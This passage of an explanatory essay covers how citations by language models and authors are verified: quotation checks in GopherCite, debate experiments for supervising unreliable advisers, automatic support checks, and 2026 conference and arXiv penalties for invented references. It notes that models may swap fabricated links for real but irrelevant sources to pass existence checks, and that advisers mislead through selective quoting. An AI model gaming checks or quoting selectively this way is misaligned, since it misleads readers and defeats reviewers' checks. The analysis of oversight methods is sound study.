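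Two-step repair fully corrected 58% of the entries with one or two wrong fields, but only 14% of those that described a different work. Repair can also hide a problem, because urlhealth accepts any page that opens. A model could replace an invented link with a real page that has little to do with the claim, and the reader would lose the warning that a dead link gives.

### What a verified quotation proves

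A program that has the source document can check whether a quotation is real by searching for the exact words, usually ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. A match proves that the words occur in the document, but the document itself may be fake, or the next sentence may reverse the quotation's meaning.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built this guarantee into GopherCite, a model that answered questions with evidence from the web. GopherCite found pages through Google, wrote an answer and copied a supporting passage. The software restricted the quotation to text that appeared in the source, so GopherCite could not invent one.

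Human raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite left unanswered the third of questions where its confidence was lowest. But a supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited text about the company's slogan as evidence.

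Researchers have also used verified quotations to help people answer questions about texts they can't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two people argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

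In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about a story. A program checked whether each of their quotations appeared in the story and showed the judge the result. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

The single adviser's quotations could be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a medical trial reports that a drug relieved pain in the first week, but that patients taking it did no better than others by the twelfth. An adviser who quotes only the first finding passes the text search. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors made with a single adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the twelfth-week finding.

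*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later tested AI judges and found that debate again did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. Most AI-written reports are closer to the single adviser's argument, since nobody argues the other side. The model in the original RLHF reading experiment quoted a genuine passage about open access that didn't support its answer. Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. Claude Opus 5's quotations from medical guidelines were all real but often too short to support its claims. Showing readers the paragraphs around each quotation would make selective quoting easier to notice.

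### Whether a model can tell that a source supports a claim

An automatic support check gives a model a claim and its source, and asks whether the source supports the claim. The best comparison of these checks with expert judgement comes from medicine. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven chatbots. The checking model judged about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search to be unsupported. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of such judgements.

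A checker that is right 88% of the time is good enough to measure how often a chatbot's sources fail, but not to judge a single citation. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8% of citations in medical papers contain major errors. At that rate, a checker with 88% accuracy on both good and bad citations would flag about 180 of every 1,000 citations, and only about 70 of those would be bad. It would also miss about 10 of the 80 bad citations.

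The reliability of automatic checks also depends on the subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, models that checked legal citations often accepted bad ones with confidence. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* states that current tools can help detect invented references but can't yet verify that a source matches a claim. That assessment is too pessimistic for short medical statements, but reasonable for arguments that depend on a careful reading.

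As evidence, it cites a 2024 test in which an AI agent had to identify the paper that a passage of scientific text referred to. The agent succeeded 35.3% of the time and people 69.7%. Current models would probably do better. The test also differs from a support check, because finding a paper takes knowledge of the literature, while a support check starts with the paper already identified. But it shows that people are an imperfect standard, since they failed on almost a third of the passages.

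Combining the methods makes a support check easier to trust. The model quotes the passage it identifies as support for the claim, a text search confirms that the passage appears in the source, and a person reads it in context. The person then only has to read a paragraph instead of a whole paper. An author can still conceal a weak citation by citing a source that the checker can't access.

### Rules and penalties in 2026

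The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) checked its submissions with a system that searched several databases and the web. The system raised false alarms that the conference calls significant, for instance when authors had translated foreign titles into English. The conference therefore had at least three people review a flagged paper before rejecting it, and authors could appeal.

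GPTZero announced that its detector would check every reference in every submission to EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language technology, and that senior members of the programme committee would verify the references it flagged. According to The Next Web, arXiv's one-year ban, announced in May, needs confirmation from a section chair and can be appealed.

| Venue | Who confirms an invented reference | Penalty |
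|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | At least three people | Rejection |
| ACL 2026 | Programme chairs and senior area chairs | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| EMNLP 2026 | Senior programme committee | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all the authors in 2026 and 2027 |
| arXiv | A section chair | A year's ban, with conditions on later submissions |

arXiv's reasoning is the opposite of the NeurIPS board's. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich of arXiv as writing that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Dietterich's argument is strongest when a paper also contains leftover instructions from a chatbot. It is weaker for a single untraceable reference, which might be a garbled real one.

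The wording of EMNLP's rule carries a similar risk, since papers with any "unverifiable" reference may face rejection, and a real but obscure report can be unverifiable. The risk depends largely on whether the committee lets authors produce the source.

There is little evidence yet that the rules deter anyone. ICLR (2025) published its policy on language models before announcing penalties that November, but many submissions still contained invented references. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (about 4%) without review, but that figure covers every kind of violation. ACL reports that reviewers found many nonexistent references and that those submissions were rejected. The automatic check then found over 100 more affected papers among those ACL had accepted. This is good evidence that software finds invented references that reviewers miss, and it suggests that many authors either didn't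 know the rule or didn't check their references.

ACL kept its penalty afterwards, and its executive decided that the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process. Journal publishers vary more. Some reject such manuscripts outright, while others allow a correction.

The number of submissions will make arXiv's rule hard to enforce. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If each paper had 40 references, a tool as accurate as CiteVerifier would flag about 1,300 honest papers a month. Volunteers would have to clear those papers before they could ban anyone fairly.

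None of these penalties covers a real source that fails to support the claim. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction and found that none explained how to assess whether a citation supports the claim beside it.

### What would remain if inventions disappeared

Existence checks need little computing and have strong support among researchers. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. The tool searches only three databases of mostly technical papers, so it would be a poor choice for a medical journal. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 70.2% strongly supported building such checks into submission systems and only 3.2% opposed it.

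AI search tools for academic literature can also prevent fabricated references. Tay found that they almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining problems, he writes, are small errors in the details and real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

In published papers, most faulty citations refer to real works, so checking that a reference exists does not catch them. In medicine, major errors in citing real works are about thirty times as common as invented references, so a perfect existence check would remove only about 3% of the citations with either fault.

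The rules could add to the poor citations that existence checks miss. An author who replaces an invented reference with a loosely related real one escapes every penalty in the table, and a model trained only to pass existence checks has an incentive to do the same. If models filled every gap this way, passing an existence check would no longer be evidence for a claim. Nobody has measured whether authors or models are making this swap.

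A fabricated citation might be swapped for a real but irrelevant paper. That is a reason to add support checks, but only a weak reason to delay existence checks, because a doubtful reader can at least open a real paper and compare it with the claim. Existence checks would also cause less harm if authors ran them before submitting. An author who has the cited paper can clear a false alarm in a minute, whereas a stranger may need an hour, and nobody has to be accused. Editors could then spend the time they save reading the few sources that a paper's conclusions depend on.
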